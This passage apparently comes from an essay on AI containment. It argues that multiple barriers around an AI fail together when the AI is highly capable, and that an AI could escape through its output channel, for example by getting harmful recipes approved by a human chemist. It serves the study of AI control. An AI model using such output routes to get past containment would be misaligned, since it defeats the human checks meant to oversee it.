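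The AI's ability is another common cause, and using different hardware doesn't remove it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an AI is very good at finding flaws and breaks each barrier with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it breaks each one with probability 0.01. On average, a barrier still fails about 10 percent of the time, as in Turchin's calculation. But the chance that all four fail is about 6.6 percent, over 600 times higher than before, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the AI is very capable. Turchin acknowledges this objection and adds that an AI might also find a route that avoids the barriers entirely.

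The output channel is such a route. Babcock and colleagues point out that an AI that gains control through its outputs does not have to break the virtual machine or anything else around it. In the battery laboratory, the designers let recipes through all four barriers, so only the chemist could stop a harmful one. If the barriers fail one time in 10,000 but she approves one harmful recipe in 20, a fifth barrier around the computer would barely reduce the total risk.
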